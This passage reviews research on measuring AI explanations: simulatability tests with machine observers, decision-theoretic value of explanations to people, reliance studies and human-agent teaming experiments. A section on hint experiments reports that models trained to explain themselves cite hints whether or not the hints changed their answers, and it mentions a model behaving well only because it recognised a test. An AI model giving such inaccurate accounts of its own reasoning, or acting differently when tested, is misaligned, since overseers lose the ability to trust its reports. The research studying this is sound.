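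One possible remedy is to hide the label names, so that the observer has to predict "Class 1" or "Class 2" and can't just label the text. Poché and colleagues tried this and found another shortcut. They tested an explanation that gave only the real name of the class, which conveys nothing about how the classifier works. It scored higher than every genuine method of the same kind because it let the observer work out which label was which.

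Poché and colleagues' observers had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. The systems being explained were classifiers, not language models that explain themselves. Poché and colleagues say that their results don't prove that observers ignore explanations. But a researcher who uses a machine observer should at least measure how well it predicts when it knows only the task. Including some useless explanations that give away the labels would show whether the test scores them highly.

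#### Stronger observers gain less

Results from the five observers that Mayne and colleagues used show how much the gain depends on who is predicting. The normalized gains in this table are calculated from each observer's average accuracies.

| Observer | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
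| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

Normalizing should make it easier to compare observers that start from different levels, but the two strongest observers still gained noticeably less. They also judged a smaller sample of questions. The five observers agreed fairly well on which models' explanations were more helpful, so a ranking of models is more trustworthy than any single figure for the gain.

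Part of the gain comes from correcting the observers' tendency to predict a changed answer when the model gave the same one. Explanations reduced Qwen3-32B's rate of this error from 38.8% to 20.4% of the questions where the answer stayed the same, and its overall accuracy rose by 11.9 points. If the explained models kept their answer on about 65% of the changed questions, the drop in this error would account for the entire rise, because 0.65 × 18.4 is about 12. A person who starts by assuming that similar questions get similar answers would have fewer such errors to correct.

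Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations can make a strong observer's predictions worse. They trained models to explain their own odd behaviour by writing reports that gave its causes and described experiments that would demonstrate them. These reports helped weak observers predict the effects of editing a prompt. Strong observers predicted less accurately with the reports than without them, because the trained models confidently described specific experiments but often predicted the results incorrectly.

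If following explanations leads to the right prediction 70% of the time, an observer who is right 60% of the time without help gains 10 percentage points by following them, while one who is right 80% of the time loses 10. A Bayesian observer who knew how reliable the explanations were would give them less weight and wouldn't lose accuracy on average. Strong observers that get worse with explanations must therefore be trusting them too much. Researchers who test explanations only on a weak machine observer could approve ones that would mislead an expert.

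### The changed questions are part of the measure

Gains for the same models differed greatly between the moral dilemmas and the diabetes questions. They also differed greatly across the seven ways of changing a question in the study with people. A researcher who reports an explanation's simulatability therefore needs to say which changed questions it was meant to help with, because the choice of questions determines what the observer needs to know.

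If the changed question is nearly a paraphrase of the original, an observer can predict that the answer will stay the same without using the explanation. If the question changes too much, predicting the answer requires knowledge that no reasonable explanation would include. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, so the observer needs to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

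Random or machine-written edits can also produce questions that make no sense, such as one about a patient whose details are medically inconsistent. Mayne and colleagues avoided this by using real records, and report that their conclusions held when they varied how many details could differ. However, because the records were real, the observers learned only how the models treat ordinary patients, not unusual ones.

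Which kind of explanation is more useful can depend on the task. In Hong and Roth's reading tests, step-by-step reasoning was far more useful than a justification written afterwards. In their study with yes-or-no questions, the two were about equally useful to machine observers, with justifications slightly more so. One likely reason is that step-by-step reasoning about a passage often brings up facts that other questions about the same passage depend on. A question about bowling pins and an edited version of it have fewer such facts in common.

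The changed questions should therefore come, ideally, from the situation in which people will rely on the predictions. A hospital that wants its doctors to predict a diagnostic model's output should test explanations on pairs of patients like its own, including the rare patients for whom a wrong prediction would be harmful.

### Helping prediction and describing the cause

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues use the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related questions. This is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that an explanation which helps prediction is faithful. Hong and Roth, who used much the same test with people, explicitly don't claim that it shows faithfulness.

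Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease from age alone, but its explanation mentions only cholesterol. An observer who believes the explanation predicts the model's answers to ten changed questions. In eight of them, the patient is younger and has lower cholesterol, so the model changes its answer and the observer predicts the change. In the ninth only age differs, in the tenth only cholesterol does, and the observer gets both wrong. The observer is right 80% of the time, even though the explanation names the wrong cause. This is more likely with real records, because related details tend to change together. To find the cause, a researcher has to change one detail at a time, even if the resulting patient is unusual.

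A faithful explanation can also have a gain of zero. The observer may already have known the cause it describes, or the changed questions may not involve that cause.

#### Asking a model about a hint

Karvonen and colleagues tested more directly whether models name a real cause of their answers. They added hints to questions, such as a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, or a remark that a professor favours one answer to a multiple-choice question. They asked each question with and without the hint to determine whether it changed the model's answer, then asked the model to explain its answer.

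The model's reply is evidence about whether the hint changed its answer, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. The prior is 0.5 because the hint had changed the answer in half of the test cases. The last column shows the posterior probability that the hint changed the answer, given that the model attributed its answer to the hint.

| Model and task | Blames the hint when it mattered | Blames the hint when it didn't | Posterior |
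|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice, before training | 38% | 3% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice, after training | 70% | 29% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, disputes, after training | 61% | 31% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, disputes, after training | 84% | 82% | 0.51 |

Before training, the larger model seldom cited the hint as a reason for its answers to the multiple-choice questions, but when it did, that was strong evidence that the hint had mattered. (The 3% is only about five cases, so 0.93 is a rough figure.) On the disputes, it never cited the hint. Training it to explain itself made it cite hints much more often, whether or not they had mattered, so each mention became weaker evidence. On the disputes, the smaller model learned to cite the hint more than four times out of five, whether or not it had mattered. Its replies therefore give little evidence of whether the hint had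 any effect, though they would seem frank to a reader who saw only a few of them.

Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong observer, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools that describe a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions of how editing a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The researchers found an explicit statement of the cause in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

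Where possible, editing the question and asking the model again is the most reliable way to find out what an edit will change. An auditor who suspects that a user's opinion swayed an answer can delete the opinion and compare the two answers. Karvonen and colleagues point out that explanations are most valuable where nobody can run such an experiment, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Researchers cannot check those explanations against a changed question, so they have to judge them by how well similar explanations did where the experiment was possible.

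## A person who decides with an AI's advice

A doctor may be able to predict which diagnosis a program will give for a patient and still not know whether to believe it. If an explanation is meant to help the doctor decide whether to follow the program's advice, we can measure it by how much it improves the doctor's decisions.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare real people with an ideal decision-maker. This imaginary person knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each true answer, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The ideal decision-maker's average payoff with evidence V is

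R(V) = sum over every v that V might turn out to be of P(v) × best expected payoff after seeing v

The value of an explanation is then R(advice and explanation) − R(advice).

Suppose an AI's advice is right in 80 of 100 cases. The explanation looks suspicious in 15 of the 20 cases where the advice is wrong and in 10 of the 80 where it is right. A person deciding alone is right 70% of the time in each of these kinds of case.

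| Explanation | Cases | Correct if the person follows the advice | Correct if the person decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks fine | 75 | 70 | 52.5 |
| Looks suspicious | 25 | 10 | 17.5 |

Without the explanation, a person does best by always following the advice, which gets 80 decisions in 100 right. With it, they do best by following the advice when the explanation looks fine and deciding alone when it looks suspicious, which gets 70 + 17.5 = 87.5 right. The explanation can therefore add 7.5 correct decisions per 100, but it adds none for someone who ignores it and always follows the advice.

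An explanation's value depends partly on the person using it. When the explanation looks suspicious, the advice is still right 40% of the time, so deciding alone helps only if the person is right more often than that. If the cases that fool the AI are also hard for people, the explanation may be worthless.

An explanation can also lose its value when the AI improves. Suppose the advice becomes right in 95% of cases, and the explanation still looks suspicious in three quarters of the wrong cases and one eighth of the right ones. The advice is then right in 76% of the suspicious cases, so a person who is right 70% of the time should follow it even then. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a related point about the advice itself. A better benchmark score can show that an AI's answers are more valuable on their own, but the combined value of the AI's and the person's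 information is usually what matters for assistance.

### Following too often, and following the wrong advice

Researchers usually say that people rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this definition doesn't distinguish between two problems. A person may misjudge how often to trust the AI, or may trust it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. The usual definition also relies on hindsight. In the example, even the ideal decision-maker accepts five wrong answers, because nothing about the explanations for those answers looked suspicious.

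A person's reliance level is how often they take the AI's answer when it differs from their own. If the 100 cases are yes-or-no questions, the person and the AI disagree on 38 of them. Only the AI is right in 24 of these, and only the person is right in the other 14. The ideal decision-maker takes the AI's answer when the explanation looks fine, which happens in 64% of the disagreements.

To split a real person's shortfall from the ideal score, we first calculate the best score anyone could get at that person's reliance level. The reliance loss is the ideal score minus this best score. The discrimination loss is this best score minus the person's actual score, and it comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

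| How the person treats disagreements | Reliance level | Best score at that level | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows unless the explanation looks suspicious | 64% | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows | 100% | 80 | 80 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Never follows | 0% | 70 | 70 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Follows at random | 64% | 87.5 | 76.4 | 0 | 11.1 |
| Follows at random, more often | 82% | 83.75 | 78.2 | 3.75 | 5.5 |

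(Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the largest possible gain, which is 7.5 here, so that they can compare different tasks.)

The person in the fourth row has the ideal reliance level but scores worse than someone who follows the advice blindly, so a reliance loss of zero doesn't mean this person should keep the same level of trust. The ideal level is right only for people who can tell good advice from bad, and anyone who can't would do best to follow the advice every time.

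### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

In the example, the ideal decision-maker knew the advice and how the explanation looked, but not the details of the case. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that the explanation is worth nothing if the ideal decision-maker also has all the details the AI used.

The proof relies on how programs produce explanations. A program calculates a saliency map, for instance, from the picture and the classifier's answer, so those two determine the map, whatever the picture really shows. Given the picture and the answer, the map therefore has a likelihood of 1 under every hypothesis about the truth. Multiplying each hypothesis's probability by 1 leaves the posterior unchanged, so the best action also stays the same.

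The AI calculates its prediction from the details of the case, so an ideal reasoner who has all those details gains nothing from the prediction either. Real people often do gain from it, which shows that they fall well short of this ideal. If an explanation helps them, it must be because they don't know something or can't work it out. The 7.5 correct decisions in the example arise for the same reason, because a decision-maker who could fully interpret the details wouldn't need the explanation to see which advice was doubtful.

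Guo and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A doctor who overlooks a faint shadow on an X-ray may notice it when a map highlights it. Someone else may have accurate beliefs but choose carelessly, as in noisy rationality. An explanation might help that person judge whether the advice is right. But a person who knows nothing about how the details or the AI's predictions relate to the truth can't judge an explanation. To help, the explanation would have to include direct information about the truth, such as the probability that the advice is correct.

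The proof doesn't apply if the explanation contains facts the person lacks, such as a blood test that the AI used and the doctor never saw. It also assumes that the ideal reasoner already knows how the details of a case relate to the true answer. A newcomer might therefore learn a lot from a labelled training example that would add nothing to what this reasoner knows.

Designers can also use this argument to estimate the most an explanation could help before they test it on anyone. Guo and colleagues did this for the decision whether to perform a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. A biopsy that found disease scored 1, a needless one scored 0, and no biopsy scored 0.5. Making ideal use of each patient's details raised the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the best fixed policy's score, so no explanation calculated from those details could help an ideal user by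 more than that.

### Predicting a model better without using it better

If explanations help because of people's limits, a simpler and more transparent model should be easier to use well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

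The first experiment randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups each saw a different version of a model that predicted apartment prices. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and its formula was either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded price for nearly all the apartments, so the four model groups differed in how the model was presented. After ten practice apartments, people in these groups guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 new ones, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

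People who saw the two-feature model's formula predicted its output best (p < 0.001), so it had the highest simulatability. But on ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden (p = 0.5). On average, people would have done better to copy the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) later summarized the average error in this work as $200,000 for the model alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $331,000 for people without it.

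The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced these apartments far too high. People who saw the formula had the information to spot this mistake, but for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, they corrected the model's price less than people who didn't see it (p = 0.003). The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price. The other apartment was real, and people who saw the formula made larger errors in pricing it (p < 0.001).

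A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave much the same results. In the third, with 1,000 people, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first says $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $800,000, the weight is 0.5. The weight distinguishes people who move towards the model's prediction from people who already agreed with it. It was about the same for the simple, open model as for the complex, hidden one.

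People who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better in the third experiment than in the first two, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment without it. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had overloaded people with information. A formula meant to help people decide can therefore distract them from the apartment itself.

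### Explanations that make advice more persuasive

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in these studies the AI alone usually did better than the person and the AI together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87%. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that persuades them to accept its advice will improve their score.

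Guo and colleagues reanalysed the hotel study in their 2025 paper on explanations. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over showing only the AI's answer. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 10). Random highlights can't help anyone tell which advice is wrong, so much of the benefit of the real ones may also have come from persuasion.

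Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the recommended answer. Each task had about 100 people in each group. After each answer, participants learned whether it was right.

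On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlighted words were added as an explanation. Scores varied little within each group, so the 95% interval for the explanation's effect is narrow. Calculated from the reported spread, it runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about half a point, so a large benefit is very unlikely. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

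Explanations for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong. The AI got 42 of the 50 reviews in a set right. If someone accepts one more right answer and one more wrong one because of the explanations, their score doesn't change.

The book reviews were an exception, because there the explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to rely on it less.

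Poor explanations probably didn't cause the disappointing result, because highlights chosen by a person did not work significantly better than automatic ones. When the AI's confidence was low, an adaptive version also highlighted evidence for the other answer. This made people disagree with the AI more often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

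Bansal and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to over-reliance. In a 2024 paper, Guo and colleagues reanalysed the logic questions and agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this accounted for little of their shortfall, most of which was discrimination loss.

The size of that discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker knows. Because every logic question is different, the main analysis in effect let the ideal decision-maker know the right answer to each one. It therefore counted some mistakes that nobody could have avoided as discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues say that a stricter analysis, which grouped similar cases, confirmed their conclusions.

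Guo and colleagues' 2025 reanalysis of the review tasks gives another reason for the result. With one partial exception, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's unaided answers already reflected. The researchers recommend testing people without explanations first, to see whether an explanation could add anything. They say this would have predicted the poor results on the reviews, though they already knew those results.

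### What reviews of the evidence find

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis by Haag (2026), found that people performed better on average with an AI that explained itself than with no AI, but that explanations added only a small gain over the AI's advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of biased results tended to report larger gains, so the small average gain may be an overestimate. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

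Some explanations could be useful and others harmful even if the average effect is small. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. These counts don't account for each study's size or quality of design.

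The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance, measured by whether they accepted correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones. Explanations can therefore do more than make advice more persuasive. The review also notes that some studies reported over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or people were short of time.

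*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a useful way to find out what an explanation adds. Its first study shows people the AI's prediction and the explanation in separate stages, so a change after the prediction isn't credited to the explanation. The paper concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

### Pointing out what people miss

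An explanation that covers everything the AI considered will include much that the person already knows. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, instead measure what a piece of information could add to a person's own decision:

complementary value = R(person's decision and the information) − R(person's decision)

In the example with 100 cases, the person's own decisions score 70 and the AI's advice could raise this to 80, so the advice has a complementary value of 10.

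The measure has been applied to an earlier study in which 5,524 people tried to spot faked videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided answers contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their answers still contained only about 30%, so more than half of the useful information in the predictions went unused. The analysis also suggested that people were missing clues such as a flickering face, which could have improved their answers more than it could have improved the AI's predictions.

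Guo and colleagues then used this idea to build a method for explaining an AI's predictions. SHAP, a standard method, divides a prediction among the features of a case, based on how the prediction changes when each feature becomes known. Their version instead divides up the improvement that the prediction could make to people's decisions. It highlights the features that give the AI information missing from people's own answers.

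They tested it on 421 people, who estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI. The researchers had disguised two of the six features as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand, but the two were about equally accurate. These are the results for the AI that used all six:

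| What people saw with the prediction | Reduction in average error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| SHAP values | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| SHAP values and the new highlights | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

The ordinary explanation added nothing to the advice, while the highlights added about one percentage point. With the AI that used only the four understandable features, people who saw the highlights reduced their error by 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three groups. If the groups were the same size, the other two averaged about 6.3. The highlights may therefore have made the advice less useful when it contained little that people didn't already know.

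Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the task so that the AI would know something people didn't. They labelled the quality of a building's materials "Feature Y", which doesn't normally happen when people buy houses. The highlights might also have worked by persuasion, because the researchers told people on screen that the highlighted features were where the AI had significant information to add to their own. The experiment had no group with randomly placed highlights, which had helped almost as much as real ones in the hotel study.

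## A person and an agent working on one task

A doctor weighing an AI's advice can usually stop to read the explanation, but when a person and an agent work on a task together, the task continues while the person reads. An explanation can therefore make the agent easier to predict and still slow the team down.

Suppose the partners earn 10 points each time the person correctly predicts the agent's next move, and nothing otherwise. If the person is right with probability 0.6, they expect 6 points per move. An explanation that raises this probability to 0.8 adds 2 expected points per move, so it is worth reading only if the person gives up less than 2 points' worth of other work to read it.

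### Building a house in Minecraft

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied this trade-off in the video game Minecraft. A person and an agent had to build a four-level house from 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The agent could chop wood, mine stone and craft tools and planks, but only the person could build. They couldn't talk, and they shared materials through a chest. The person could always see the agent's view of the game in a corner of the screen.

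The agent used two small decision trees, which the researchers wrote by hand. It used the first to infer what the person was doing, such as building or chopping wood. It used the second to choose its own next job, based on that inference and the state of the work. People saw no explanation, a status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", or the trees with the active branches highlighted.

In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted them to ask multiple-choice questions, a standard way of testing awareness of a situation. The table compares the answers with those of people who saw no explanation.

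| Level of awareness | Example of a question | Status phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How much wood is in the chest? | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Comprehension | Does the agent consider whether the human is chopping? | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Projection | What will the agent do next? | No significant gain | Better (p < 0.05) |

The projection questions come closest to measuring predictability, and only the tree improved people's answers to them. But people could read the answers to many of the harder questions directly from the tree, so their scores partly reflect how well they remembered it. They were also only watching, so they were free to study the tree.

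In the second study, 30 other people built the house, first alone and then once with each display. All had at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. Their solo building times fell into two clusters, and the researchers called the 13 slower people novices and the 17 faster ones experts.

Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with the tree or no explanation (p < 0.05 for each). The tree gave them no significant benefit. Experts were slower with explanations than without (t(33) = 2.09, p < 0.05), and they also did worse when the display included the agent's guess about what they were doing. Based on a calculation from the test statistics, the type of display accounted for about 30% of the variation in novices' building times, after allowing for differences between people. For experts, whether they had an explanation accounted for about 12%.

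The coordination example can reproduce this pattern with invented figures:

| Builder and display | Chance without it | Chance with it | Value per move | Cost of reading | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, status phrase | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Novice, tree | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Expert, either display | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

An expert has less to learn and loses more building work for each second spent reading. Paleja and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. But they didn't measure people's chance of anticipating the agent during building, or how much building work people lost by reading. With both free to vary, the example could fit almost any result. People's ratings of their workload didn't differ significantly between displays, so the evidence that reading took attention away from building comes only from the building times. Experts might instead have lost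 time trying to steer the agent once they saw that it responded to them.

The groups are also small, and the researchers divided people into novices and experts only after looking at their solo times. People rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent than the one without an explanation, and felt closer to it.

### Letting people change the agent

In Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, 50 people played Overcooked-AI, a research version of a cooperative cooking game. Each person made soup with an agent for four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen a barrier forced the partners to pass ingredients to each other. In the other they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients scored more. The researchers divided people into five groups of ten:

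- People in the editing group could inspect and rewrite the agent's decision tree between rounds.
- A second group had an agent that retrained itself on their recent play for five minutes between rounds, and then saw its new tree.
- A third group could look at a fixed tree but not change it.
- A fourth group had the same fixed agent without seeing its tree.
- The last group had a neural network that had trained with many simulated partners, and saw nothing of how it worked.

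Seeing the fixed tree gave people no measurable advantage over not seeing it. The researchers had simplified the trees to two or three possible outcomes, so people may have learned the agent's habits just as quickly by watching it. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people did better when they could edit the tree than when they could only see it (p < 0.05), but this was not the case in the kitchen with the barrier.

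The neural network beat all four other versions in the kitchen with the barrier, but was not significantly better than the editable agent in the optional kitchen. This isn't a fair test of transparency, because the neural network was a stronger player to begin with. With simulated partners in the optional kitchen, it scored 295 points and the tree scored 171.

The coordination example can't represent editing, because it treats the agent's behaviour as fixed. It also fails when the agent adapts by itself. Suppose the agent notices that the person has guessed wrong and adjusts, so that the team still scores 6 points. Raising the person's chance from 0.6 to 0.8 then adds only 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8 points to the expected score, which is less than the 1 point the team loses when the person reads the explanation.

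Adaptation can also make an explanation more valuable. If the agent has changed its habits since the last round, a person relying on memory might guess its moves correctly only 40% of the time. An explanation that restores accuracy to 80% would be worth 4 points per move, if wrong guesses again earn nothing. In the optional kitchen, teams with the self-training agent improved over the four rounds, but people found working with it less fluent than working with an agent they could edit.

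### An agent that announces one thing and does another

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, used the same cooking game with an agent that had learned its behaviour and chose among subtasks such as fetching an onion or serving soup. Of the 38 participants, 14 got no explanations, 14 saw the agent's chosen subtask as text and 10 heard it spoken. To avoid a constant stream of messages, the agent sent them mainly at useful moments, such as when the person was in its way, and then waited at least six seconds before sending another.

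Teams without explanations averaged 125 points and teams with them averaged 114, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). The gap is about half a soup per round, since each soup earns 20 points according to *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025), which describes the agent's design.

Scores rose by 9.3 points per round with explanations and by 4.6 without (p = 0.087), and Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. But straight lines through these averages would put the teams with explanations about 18 points behind in the first round and 4 behind in the last. These teams may only have been catching up after a poor start, perhaps caused by the messages distracting them at first.

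People who heard the agent speak felt a weaker bond with it, rating it 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for those who read text and 4.7 for those who got no explanation (p = 0.003). Fernandes and Sardinha argue that speech makes people see an agent as a partner that will do what it says, but this agent reconsidered its subtask at every step. One participant complained that it kept announcing one action and doing another. The computer voice, whose quality varied between browsers, may also have contributed to the difference, and some people in the text group hardly noticed the messages.

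An unreliable announcement can be worse than none. If the agent does what it announces only 55% of the time, a person who always believes it has a 0.55 chance of anticipating the next move, compared with 0.6 without help. The team loses half a point per move even if listening carries no penalty. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a different approach, in which a separate program predicts the agent's next few steps and draws them on the screen as arrows. Fernandes and Sardinha report that this approach improved coordination.

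### When the agent is the observer

The agent may be unsure of the person's goal. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025), people walked to one of four work stations while an agent figured out which tool to bring. Whenever the person moved away from a station, the agent multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled the rest. One group could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, another could check by pressing a button, and a third had no such display.

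With 279 people, this is by far the largest of these studies, and it found almost no difference in the number of steps the teams took (p = 0.965). Time and workload didn't differ significantly either. The display may have added little to what people could infer from the agent's movements.

Satisfaction scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.11). The claim in the paper's subtitle, that sharing these beliefs improves how people perceive the collaboration, is based instead on written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. About half the people who always saw the display described trying to influence the agent, while 36% of those without it said they were confused.

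### What researchers can measure during the work

These studies use several measures of joint work, and each can miss something that another would catch.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction questions asked mid-task | Whether the person can foresee the agent's next move | Whether they would have thought about it unasked, or can use the answer |
| Awareness tests | What the person knows about the situation and how the agent decides | How much of that knowledge matters for the job |
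| Idle time | Time lost waiting for a partner | Work that is busy but useless, and pauses that are sensible |
| Joint score or completion time | Whether the team got the job done | Who did the work, and why the result changed |
| Workload ratings | How demanding the task felt overall | Brief moments of overload |

Asking people questions during a task also interrupts the work being measured. For this reason, Paleja and colleagues tested awareness and building speed on different people in the Minecraft studies. As a result, nobody can check whether the people who understood the agent best also built fastest. A compromise would be to ask prediction questions in only some rounds and use the other rounds to estimate how much the questions slow people down.

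Idle time is useful for finding serious failures. In an example from the group's later paper, a person put an ingredient on the counter for the agent to pick up, but the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining round and the team scored nothing. An agent can also get in the way while staying busy, which idle time wouldn't show. In the tea-making study with a robot arm, the time people took to identify the right cup was a more direct measure of whether they understood the robot.

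A team's score can stay the same while the division of work changes. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that people cooking with an AI tended to deliver the finished dishes instead of filling the pots, with no visible effect on the team's performance.

Eye tracking can show where a person is looking without interrupting them, and *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) describes its use in manufacturing. It would show whether someone looked at an explanation, but not whether they understood it. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), most people said it was hard to pay attention to messages from an AI teammate, but those who read them said they avoided duplicating the AI's work. Knowing who looked at a message would help, because an average over both groups could hide a useful message that few people read.

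### Choosing when to explain

If a person's attention is limited, an agent should explain itself only when the person needs it to. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, found that people want a kitchen robot to give brief explanations of surprising actions. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), 12 people worked with an agent that sent messages before every physical action, only when it judged them useful, or not at all. In interviews, they said that constant messages disrupted their work and silence made the agent's intentions unclear.

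In the coordination example, suppose an explanation raises the person's chance of anticipating the agent to 0.8, and reading it subtracts 1 point. The agent should explain when it estimates that the person's current chance is below 0.7. If the person is busy and reading would subtract 2 points, the threshold drops to 0.6.

Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built and tested a robot that estimates a person's plan while they cook together. It compares the person's movements with those it would expect under each possible plan, and updates its beliefs by the formula

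P(plan now) ∝ exp(−difference / T) × λ^n × P(plan before)

Here T sets how much a mismatch in movement counts, n is the number of times the robot has explained that plan, and λ > 1 represents how much of an explanation the person retains. The robot gives an explanation when the probability that the person has the plan it expects falls below a threshold.

Suppose the robot expects the person to fetch a plate, but they might be going for lettuce, and it starts with a probability of 0.5 for each plan. The person moves towards the lettuce, which is four times as likely under the lettuce plan as under the plate plan. The probability of the plate plan falls to 0.2, which is below the robot's threshold of 0.3, so the robot gives an explanation.

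As printed, the formula wrongly applies λ^n again at every update, whereas Bayes' rule counts a single explanation only once. With λ = 2, if the next three movements fit both plans equally well, the probability of the plate plan rises to 0.33, 0.50 and then 0.67. The robot's confidence that the person has understood grows without any new evidence.

Gao and colleagues tested the robot by having people make two orders of apple juice with it. Ten people got explanations timed by this method, ten got them after 9.3 seconds without any action, and seven got none. The explanations named the current goal and action of both partners, so people could also have worked faster just by following instructions.

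The researchers report that the group with the timed explanations finished the first order faster than the group with none (p = 0.044), although the three groups didn't differ significantly overall (p = 0.152). These figures are inconsistent, because with the reported overall F of 2.04, even the largest gap between two groups should have a p-value above 0.05 in a standard test, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that the timing itself mattered is even weaker, as the comparison with the 9.3-second rule gave p = 0.12. People did rate the robot as more helpful with the timed explanations than with either alternative.

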